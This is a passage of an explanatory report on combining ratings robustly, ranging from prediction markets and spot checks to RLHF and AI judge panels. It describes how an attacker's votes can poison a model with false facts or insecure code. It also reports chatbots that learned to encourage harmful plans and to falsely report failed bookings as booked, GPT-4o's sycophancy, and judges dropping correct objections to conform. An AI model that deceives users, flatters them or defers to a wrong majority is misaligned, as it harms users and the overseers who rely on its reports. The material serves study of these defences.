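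A very large trade isn't proof of manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so someone with better information than the market would have made the same bet.

Some traders can manipulate the outcome of a bet instead of its price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found this in very short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices. Traders who held a bet bought or sold the currency just before the deadline, pushing it to the level at which their bet paid. This became much less common after Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price over a period of time.

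A company would face a similar problem if its reviewers could bet on their own verdicts. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyzes two people who may trade on an outcome that their votes then decide. If the second is likely enough to trade, the first sets a price that lets the two share a profit. The second then votes to make the trades profitable, regardless of what that person knows. In one case, a 5% chance that the second person would trade was enough to cause this.

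Like the Influence Limiter, a market needs the right answer to become known within a reasonable time. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't need this, which Prelec and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over markets.

When checking is possible but expensive, a company could check one in twenty questions at random and refund all bets on the others. Traders would still have a reason to be honest, but the expected cost of the $500 attack would fall to $25, and an informed trader's expected profit would fall by the same factor.

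### Finding reliable raters with a few checks

Spot checks can also help without a market. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to use crowd ratings to pick the best items from a large collection. Only a share α of the raters are reliable, and α can be well below one half. The others can cooperate, know how the reliable raters behave, and rate however they like. The manager can personally check a few items.

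Without those checks, the task would be impossible. Suppose 20% of raters are reliable. Attackers could form four more groups of the same size, each copying the reliable raters' pattern of scores but applying it to different items. All five groups would look equally consistent, and the ratings alone would not show which one was honest.

The solution works because reliable raters broadly agree about which items are better, so they form a group containing at least a share α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate groups that large, or five if α is 20%. The manager can check a few items, compare each group's ratings with the results, and keep the group that matches best.

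In a simple case, a manager needs at most four checks to eliminate every group that disagrees with the reliable one. Suppose each group gives a single verdict on each answer, the reliable group is never wrong, and the manager's checks are always correct. The manager repeatedly picks an answer on which two remaining groups disagree and checks it, which eliminates at least one of them. The limit is four whether each group has 20 members or 200,000.

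Real ratings are harder to sort into groups because each person rates only a few items, so two reliable raters may have no items in common. Steinhardt and colleagues use the known ratings to fill in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, marking each person's estimated favorites. They require the completed rows to follow only a limited number of patterns, which lets the method find agreement between people who never rated the same thing. Each row can also mark only a fixed share of items as good, so a spammer can't gain influence by praising half the items.

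They then prove how many ratings are enough. Let β be the share of items the manager wants to select, and let ε be the loss in average quality the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many items as raters, the method needs, up to a constant factor,

- log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) checks by the manager, and
- 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater.

The average quality of the selected items is then within ε of that of the best possible selection, with at least 99% probability. Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. The next table shows how they grow.

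| Change | Manager's checks | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many raters and items | No change | No change |
| Half as many reliable raters | Slightly more | 8 times as many |
| Half the acceptable loss of quality | About 4 times as many | 16 times as many |

The formulas show how the work grows but aren't a practical plan. If 20% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the top 10% of items with a loss of at most 0.1, the first formula gives about 6,200 checks, and the second gives 12.5 million ratings per person before the constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per person is probably higher than necessary, while the number of checks is close to the minimum.

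Fake accounts still do harm because they reduce α, the share of raters who are reliable. If an attacker opens enough of them to cut α from 20% to 2%, each rater has to do a thousand times as much work. The manager's work grows only slightly, so the attack mainly burdens the honest raters.

### Keeping several answers until someone checks

*List-decodable learning* generalizes this idea. When most of the data may be false, no method can guarantee one correct answer, but it may still be possible to produce a short list that contains an answer close to the truth, and then use a little trusted evidence to choose from the list.

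For example, 1,000 raters might estimate the safe dose of a medicine. The 300 honest raters answer about 10 milligrams, while two groups of 350 attackers answer 50 and 100. The median is 50, five times too high. A list-decoding method returns every value supported by at least 30% of raters, which here gives 10, 50 and 100. Checking a dosing table once is then enough to identify the correct dose.

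This eases the earlier trade-off between stopping attackers and stopping dissenters, because a list for the painkiller answer can include both 8 and 1. If the company lists every view held by at least two of the eleven raters, the list has at most five candidates. Two attackers can add a false one, but a reliable check will reject it, so the attack only wastes the checker's time.

The method depends heavily on the manager's own judgment. Steinhardt and colleagues define raters as reliable if their ratings broadly agree with the manager's. Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, and each can make many random errors, but they have to put the items in roughly the same order. If the manager believes that dangerous doses are safe, the method will reject the pharmacists and keep the raters who share the manager's mistake.

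Attackers also mustn't know in advance which items the manager will check, so Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager choose items at random after everyone else has rated. They assign items to raters at random too, so attackers can't all choose to rate the same item. Random assignment resembles X's use of solicited ratings and has the same drawback for experts.

Random checks are poor at catching rare lies. A group that is honest about 95% of items has a 60% chance of passing ten random checks, and reducing that chance to 1% takes 90 checks. The guarantee also covers only average quality. If a company selects 1,000 answers with a permitted average loss of 0.01, and each answer is either good (1) or dangerous (0), the selection can include ten more dangerous answers than the best possible one. That may be enough for an attacker who cares about one particular answer.

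### Comparing and combining the methods

Each method replaces the assumption that most raters are right with a different one, and attackers can exploit each of them differently.

| Method | What it assumes | Who can still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular rule | Raters are honest and can predict how others will answer | Small groups who give false votes and extreme predictions |
| Schoenebeck and Tao's version | Voters know how many partisans each side has | Groups whose size the honest voters misjudge |
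| Prediction market | The question resolves, and informed traders have enough money | Attackers willing to lose more than informed traders can bet, and anyone who can influence the outcome |
| Spot checks | The checker is right, and reliable raters make up at least a known share of the crowd | A corrupt checker, and groups who lie about only a few items |

Spot checks are the safest of these methods for medical answers, which a dosing table or an independent pharmacist can verify. The other methods can still help decide what to check. A company could compare the surprisingly popular answer with the majority's and examine every case where they differ. An attacker who creates a false difference would then cause one unnecessary check rather than the loss of a good answer.

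Attackers could also hide a real difference, as the 9% did in the earlier example, so the company should check a random sample of the answers on which the two methods agree. Suppose the methods differ on 50 of 1,000 answers, and the other 950 include 20 dangerous answers that attackers have hidden. If the company checks 50 of the 950 at random, it has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of the 20. If it finds one, it will know that it can't rely on the predictions to show where the problems are.

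## Human feedback in AI training: poisoning and overruled testers

Spot checks need someone who can tell whether an answer is right, but AI companies also train models on votes that nobody checks. A thumbs-up from an attacker looks the same as one from a satisfied customer, and researchers have shown that one persistent user could exploit such votes to plant false information in a model. Companies can also make the mistake of giving feedback too little weight, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released an update despite doubts from some of its expert testers.

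### How one user's votes can change a model

*Poisoning* means corrupting the feedback or data an AI system learns from. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may seem hard to poison, because each user's votes are a tiny part of the total and users can only rate what the model writes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these obstacles would stop an attacker with an ordinary account. The attacker words questions so that the model gives a chosen false answer about half the time, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. When the company next trains the model on users' votes, the update changes it for everyone.

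The MIT researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The model picked false claims about nonexistent animals in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

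Ordinary votes did little to dilute the attacker's. With 100 votes from the attacker and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's votes all support the same claim, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. An attacker with 1% of all votes can therefore hold nearly all the votes on one obscure subject. By contrast, the median of eleven scores tolerates five false ones only because the other six rate the same answer.

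In principle, a pharmacist could correct an obscure dose in the same way. But the attack needed about 100 votes for a statistically clear effect, and few honest people would rate the same point 100 times. This kind of training gives more influence to people who vote repeatedly, and attackers have more reason to do that.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered freely instead of choosing between two statements. Even with 2,000 false votes out of 5,000, the model's free answers still reflected what it had already learned about the animals and the news. With 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was programming, where only 200 false votes led the model to write the insecure code the attacker wanted in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach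 it a new fact.

The training method also mattered. The main experiments used a method that learns from single votes. The researchers repeated the attack with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They call the effect comparable, but their figures are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They also trained only small open models, and commercial companies may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test.

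### Users who reward harmful answers

Votes can damage a model even when nobody is attacking it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on votes from users simulated by other language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot about problems such as drug use or violent urges. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

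When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to recognize them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The votes of the other 98% didn't prevent this, because a model can treat each user differently, and those votes trained it in how to treat the people who cast them.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Random checks could miss the problem too, because someone reading 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a gameable user.

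Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behavior did little to reduce the harm, even when these made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After the filtering, it lied less but talked users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

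The simulation probably made gameable users easier to recognize than real ones, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers left out such hints, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But no real people took part. A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product the following year.

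### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals and made more use of fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please users by flattering them or agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

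Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but test users liked it and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company decided that the testers' impressions alone were not enough reason to hold back the update.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

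The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges live tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please voters would do well in such a test whether or not its answers were good, so the test could miss errors that the training had introduced. The expert testers provided separate evidence because they judged how the model behaved, not just whether they liked its answers.

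The testers were right that something was wrong, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, so OpenAI had no specific claim from them to check. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. The company also had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

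Hindsight also makes their warning look stronger than it was, because the public learned about it after the launch failed. To decide how much weight to give such a warning, OpenAI would also have to count the times when testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Suppose one vague concern in ten points to a serious fault. By the formula for heeding dissent, canceling a launch over such a concern would be worth it only if a bad launch did more than nine times as much harm as a needless cancellation. Taking a few days to find out what bothered the testers would be much easier to justify.

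After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good. It said it would formally treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as possible reasons to stop a release. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company keeps this commitment, because they wouldn't know that testers had stopped a launch unless the company reported it. If the company published testers' concerns and its response to each, outsiders could check. They could also see how often vague concerns prove right.

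### Raters who misstate their preferences

Some raters care about the result enough to exaggerate. An annotator who likes short answers might mark down even good long ones to push the model further toward brevity. Under a strategyproof method, that annotator would gain nothing by lying.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't have this property. An and Du (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on pairwise comparisons can amount to a voting rule called the *Borda count*, even if the designers never meant to choose one. Under this rule, a response earns a point each time a rater prefers it to another response.

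Suppose five raters rank responses X, Y and Z, and a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, X, Z, so X wins with 8 points to Y's 7. If the two pretend to think X is the worst, X drops to 6 points and Y wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage such lies can do. Its simplest example has two raters and two responses. For illustration, suppose rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about safety warnings. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on brevity and has no warnings. The company wants to maximize the raters' total satisfaction.

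| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| What rater 1 reports after pretending to dislike warnings | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the company chooses A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warnings, the company chooses B, which raises rater 1's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves rater 2 with none.

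With more raters, a single liar can do more damage. Suppose ten raters each get 0.9 units of satisfaction from response A and none from B, while an eleventh gets 0.1 from B and none from A. The method accepts claims of up to 10 units. The eleventh rater claims 10 units for a feature that only B has and nobody cares about, such as a decorative border. B now appears to win by 10 to 9, and the group's true satisfaction falls from 9 to 0.1.

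Raters in RLHF don't state numbers like these, but a rater who makes the same choice every time appears to have a strong preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one liar can have this kind of effect on a published method designed for raters with conflicting preferences. This worst case requires the honest raters to have much milder preferences than the liar claims.

Making the method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve only 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that when there are three or more possible outcomes and raters may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater or never choose some of the outcomes.

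Suppose each of eleven raters has a favorite response that nobody else likes, and all eleven share a second choice they like almost as much. If a favorite is worth 1 to its rater, a rule that follows one rater gives a total of 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 11.

Asking raters for more detailed feedback doesn't remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) considers raters who rank several options and want the final ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs as possible. With five or more options and an even number of raters, no strategyproof rule both treats all raters alike and respects every unanimous preference. The same is true with four options if the number of raters is a multiple of four.

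### The pessimistic median

The median of scores on a single scale avoids these results because each rater simply wants the score to be close to their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to models with many features. Their method, the *pessimistic median*, works in three steps:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature, such as brevity, and how uncertain the estimate is.
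2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' values.
3. It chooses the model behavior that does best under the least favorable medians that the uncertainty allows.

If the company can adjust brevity and warnings independently, the model will give more warnings when the median value for warnings is positive and fewer when it is negative. A rater who wants more warnings can't gain by claiming to dislike them, since that could only lower the median. Exaggerating doesn't help either, as with the ordinary median.

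The protection is only approximate, because the method must estimate what raters value from a limited number of comparisons. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee on overall satisfaction needs even more data, because one part of the possible loss grows with the number of raters. To keep that part constant with ten times as many raters, the company would need 100 times as many comparisons from each rater.

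The method also assumes that features can vary independently. In the two-rater example, the shorter response has no warnings, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Features are often linked like this in real responses, for example because a longer answer has more room for warnings.

Like the ordinary median, the pessimistic median can ignore a correct minority. If two pharmacists strongly value a warning about high doses and nine other raters don't care about it, the median value is zero and the model isn't rewarded for giving the warning. Kleine Buening and colleagues aim to satisfy raters with different preferences, so their results don't show what happens when some raters know more than others.

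### Estimating which annotators are reliable

Defenses against false or careless labels often try to measure each annotator's reliability. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to do this, which adds one number, β, to the usual formula for predicting an annotator's choices. The probability that the annotator prefers response A to response B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward that the system has learned from all the annotators together. A high β means that the annotator usually picks the response with the higher reward, and a β near zero means that the choices look random. If most annotators wrongly prefer a dangerous dose, the learned reward will favor it too, and a pharmacist who disagrees will get a low β.

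*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Dawid-Skene method, which infers annotators' reliability from their agreement with one another. The system discards pairs of responses that it classifies as tied and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

The method improved most results. For example, a small Llama model trained with DPO won 46.6% of comparisons on a test of difficult questions, up from 43.7% without the method. But AI judges decided those comparisons, and they may miss errors that only an expert would catch.

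The system also discarded many more pairs as ties. Their share rose from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other. Some of those pairs were surely too close to call. In others, a few annotators may have seen a real flaw that the rest missed. Among the pairs the system keeps, a nine-to-two split gets about three-quarters of the weight of a unanimous vote if all eleven annotators seem equally reliable. The two dissenters reduce the majority's influence on the model but don't reverse it.

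One of the datasets has labels from both domain experts and ordinary annotators, but the main results don't compare the two groups' reliability scores. The lowest scores went mainly to people who had labeled very few examples, so an expert who labels only a handful of difficult cases could look like one of the worst annotators.

Another option is to filter people by how consistent their answers are. A pharmacist who rejects the same wrong dose every time would pass, even if everyone else accepted it. But this filter isn't neutral either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in particular directions, and that removing those annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

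### A defense that can reverse a rater's labels

A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the system reverses the wrong rater's labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method that learns a trust value for each rater. The method uses labels from raters with positive values, mostly ignores labels from raters with values near zero, and reverses labels from raters with negative values.

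Unlike many researchers who test such defenses, they measured what happens when reliable raters are in the minority. With three reliable raters and one who always favored the worse option, the method learned the right preferences in all 200 simulated runs. With one reliable rater and three who favored the worse option, it learned the reverse in every run.

The labels alone can't prevent this because they fit the reversed version equally well, as with the Dawid-Skene method. Hosseini and colleagues start the system with no preferences and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group determines which version the system learns.

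Random raters matter much less because their ratings don't consistently favor any answer. In tests with every possible mix of ten reliable, random and adversarial raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. A correct minority can therefore prevail if the other raters are guessing. Two pharmacists would have a good chance against nine people who are guessing, but not against nine who share a misconception.

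In that last case, if the pharmacists disagreed with the others on nearly every comparison, the method would reverse their labels and count their warnings as further evidence that the dangerous answers were good, which is worse than ignoring them. The method would probably trust them somewhat if they disagreed only about doses, but the majority's labels would still decide those comparisons.

These tests used artificial raters and a simple learned reward. The researchers also used the method to train simulated robots, and most of the raters were reliable each time. They haven't shown how the method would work with human annotators and a large language model.

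### Treating dissent as noise

Another type of defense changes the training formula, often on the assumption that some share of the labels has been switched at random. This can erase dissent completely. If a company assumes that 18% of labels are wrong, it would expect almost exactly a nine-to-two vote when all eleven raters really agree. The reward gap that best fits such a vote is normally about 1.5, but under this assumption it becomes extremely large because the formula treats the two dissenting votes as errors.

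Random errors are also a poor model of an attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who reverse a few chosen labels to steer the model toward a particular goal. According to the paper, earlier defenses for training on a fixed dataset mostly assumed random errors. It proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberate reversals.

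This defense matches the threat better, but its limit on what a few labels can change also applies when those labels are correct. To measure how often it blocks correct labels, researchers could take a dataset with known answers, have a few experts correct errors that most raters make, and count how many corrections remain after the defense is applied. An ordinary accuracy score wouldn't show this, since such cases may be only a small part of the test.

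### Limits on each user

A company could also limit how many votes it uses from each person. With a limit of ten, the attacker in the MIT study would need 20 accounts to cast the same 200 votes. Phone numbers for those accounts would cost about $60 a month, at the $3 each used in the Community Notes estimate. The limit would stop a casual troublemaker but not an organized group.

It would also discard most of the votes of a pharmacist who carefully checked 200 answers about medicines. A limit on votes about the same claim would probably do less harm, because an attacker has to repeat one claim many times, while an expert is more likely to correct many different errors. The company would need a way to recognize when two differently worded answers make the same claim, and attackers would try to evade it.

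### Errors that users notice and models miss

The surest protection against false votes is to replace votes with rewards a computer can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this gives an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, as long as the company controls the whole process. The method works for mathematics and some programming tasks, but it wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery, because no simple check can distinguish kindness from sycophancy.

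A company could ask AI models to rate such answers instead, but it would lose some information that only users provide. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors, such as a wrong name or a missing condition, into good answers to 500 difficult questions. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without simulated feedback from a user who explained the problem.

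Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from under half to about 80%. In a test using complaints from 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain because an AI model rated whether each problem had been fixed, and its ratings often differed from those of human reviewers.

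Even when the simulated user said only that something was wrong, Gemini fixed about 90% of the errors and Qwen fixed about 60%. This gives some support to taking testers seriously when they can't say exactly what bothers them. But every answer in this experiment contained an error, so the result doesn't show how much damage false complaints would do.

AI judges often failed to recognize the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases in which Gemini fixed the error only with the help of feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. It preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time, and 34% of the time in the real conversations. The judge seemed to give more weight to style than to whether the error was fixed.

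Any company that uses an AI model to filter out suspicious votes may discard a user's vote because the model can't detect the error that the user noticed.

A company could still use disagreements between users and the model to find possible errors. It could send a sample of them to human experts and hold back the votes until the experts had decided. Many honest complaints wouldn't lead to a correction. In the real conversations, an AI model judged that only 48% of complaints should change the answer for everyone, and that the rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

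## Panels of AI judges

An AI judge that rewards style over correctness is likely to do so repeatedly, so many developers use a panel of judges instead. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, three models checked the same answers point by point. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the points, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. With a single judge, the score would have depended heavily on which model the developers picked, and a majority vote reduces that dependence.

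Small panels of AI judges provide most of the benefit of larger ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that bias fell most when a second judge was added, and that judges beyond the third made little difference. But voting can't correct mistakes that the judges share.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate judges may therefore not be more independent.

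Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A model that was right where the grader was wrong lost marks, as the two pharmacists would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

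k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though a company would need known answers to identify that member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this rate would have been about 0.02%.

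The obvious remedies did little. Using only one judge from each company gave 1.93 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step gave 1.94. Better ways of weighting the votes, including the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the size of a panel matters less than how much its judges' errors overlap.

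Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six votes. That comparison favors people because their own most common label counted as correct. But ambiguous labels don't fully explain the models' overlap, since the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on a test with definite answers.

### How often the lone judge is right

If two judges often make the same mistake, a third judge they outvote should sometimes be right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this happens. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions from six standard tests. They first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own in two rounds of debate.

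The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. That share ranged from 14% on a pronoun-reference test to 47% on a common-sense test. By the earlier rule for heeding alarms, always siding with the lone model would be worthwhile only if ignoring a correct lone model did about three times as much harm as overruling a correct majority.

He and colleagues trained a small classifier to be more selective. It isn't a language model but a set of decision trees, and it uses 22 features of each debate:

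- Ten describe how the models behaved, such as whether the lone model held its position, introduced new arguments or won endorsements from the others.
- Four describe the votes and how they changed.
- Eight are GPT-4o's assessments of each side's reasoning.

The classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the lone model is right, and it reverses the majority if that probability is above a threshold. He and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test, requiring that at least 95% of correct majority verdicts be left unchanged. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o read the whole debate and decide who was right. In the table, net gain is the number of correct reversals minus the number of wrong ones, as a share of all 1,754 questions.

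| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Share correct | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2% |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4% |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7% |

The classifier was usually right when it intervened, but it missed more than three-quarters of the correct minorities. The reported gain is also somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions they used to measure the results. With a single threshold for all six tests, the gain fell to 1.1%.

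He et al. attribute the arbiter's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the explanation, but the arbiter did pick out correct minorities better than chance, at 42.7% against a base rate of 25.5%. It also reversed 164 verdicts, compared with the classifier's 48. The arbiter would be a better choice than the classifier if ignoring a correct minority did more than 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong reversal. A stronger model than GPT-4o might also do better.

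In six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals, the lone model had behaved just like a correct dissenter, for example by holding firm and offering arguments that seemed independent. An attacker who controlled one judge could make it behave that way.

On the pronoun test, which has only two possible answers per question, agreement after a debate was no more reliable than a majority vote on a split question. The majority was right on 86% of the split questions, while He and colleagues' totals imply that the models were right on only about 84% of the questions on which all three agreed.

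### What discussion does to disagreement

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how debate can produce agreement of this kind. Seven models from seven companies judged whether each of 600 programs was correct, and Shu ran each program's full set of tests to check the verdicts. The models first judged each program without seeing the others' verdicts. In each of three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, then judged the program again.

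After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

These figures cover only the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges had disagreed more about the excluded programs, so the results describe the easier cases. The same pattern appeared when Shu left out the judge that gave most of the unreadable verdicts.

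The judges might have converged because they persuaded each other, deferred to the majority, or had a second chance to answer. Shu separated these explanations by changing what the judges saw before they answered again. The next table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the first, blind verdicts) | 43.2% |
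| A request to take a careful second look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Having a judge take a second look, with no other judge involved, produced about 80% of the increase. Adding reasoning to the bare verdicts increased the effect by only 4.3 percentage points, and some of that may come from the longer prompt rather than from persuasion.

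Other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way a judge changed its own verdict. Even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes went toward the majority the judge saw. In one real discussion, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers considered the program correct.

### Why an outside check should come first

Shu also tested an outside check, which ran only a fifth of each program's tests and used the result in place of one judge's vote. A single vote can change a seven-judge verdict only if the judges are split four to three. Ten of the 291 programs had such a split before the discussion, and the check could correct the verdict on two of them. Two programs still had such a split after one round of discussion, and none did after two. The check changed no verdicts in any later round.

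Correcting two programs is a small gain, but disagreement among the judges also helps identify which verdicts to check. In the blind verdicts on all 600 programs, the judges split four to three on 98, and the majority was wrong on 34 of those. Running the full tests on these 98 would therefore expose roughly twice as many errors as testing 98 programs at random. Once a discussion has made nearly every verdict unanimous, the votes are no longer useful for choosing which programs to test.

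A company can avoid this by recording the blind verdicts and checking the disputed outputs before the judges see each other's verdicts or reconsider their own. Limiting the number of rounds wouldn't help much, because 93% of the convergence happened in the first round.

Judges that give in may also keep some trace of their original view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of correct answers changed to the peers' answer.

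Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity at the moment the models gave in. In three of the four, that activity still represented the unstated fact behind the original answer (here, Spain) clearly more than an unrelated alternative. This doesn't show that the models still believed their first answer, and nobody has yet used the method to protect correct minorities on a judge panel. Hiding one model's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%, so judges that do have to confer should probably be able to see their first verdicts.

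### When discussion helps

Discussion can also help a correct minority prevail. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. The models had to work out each character's type. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each.

The teams' accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. GPT-5 broke any ties, which may have helped the teams, but the individual models also improved by 22 to 42 percentage points. These gains are measured against the models' first answers, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to reason, as in Shu's second-look test.

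Stronger models were much better at resisting a mistaken majority. When they started in a wrong majority, two strong models switched to the right answer 30% and 34% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a weak model. These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

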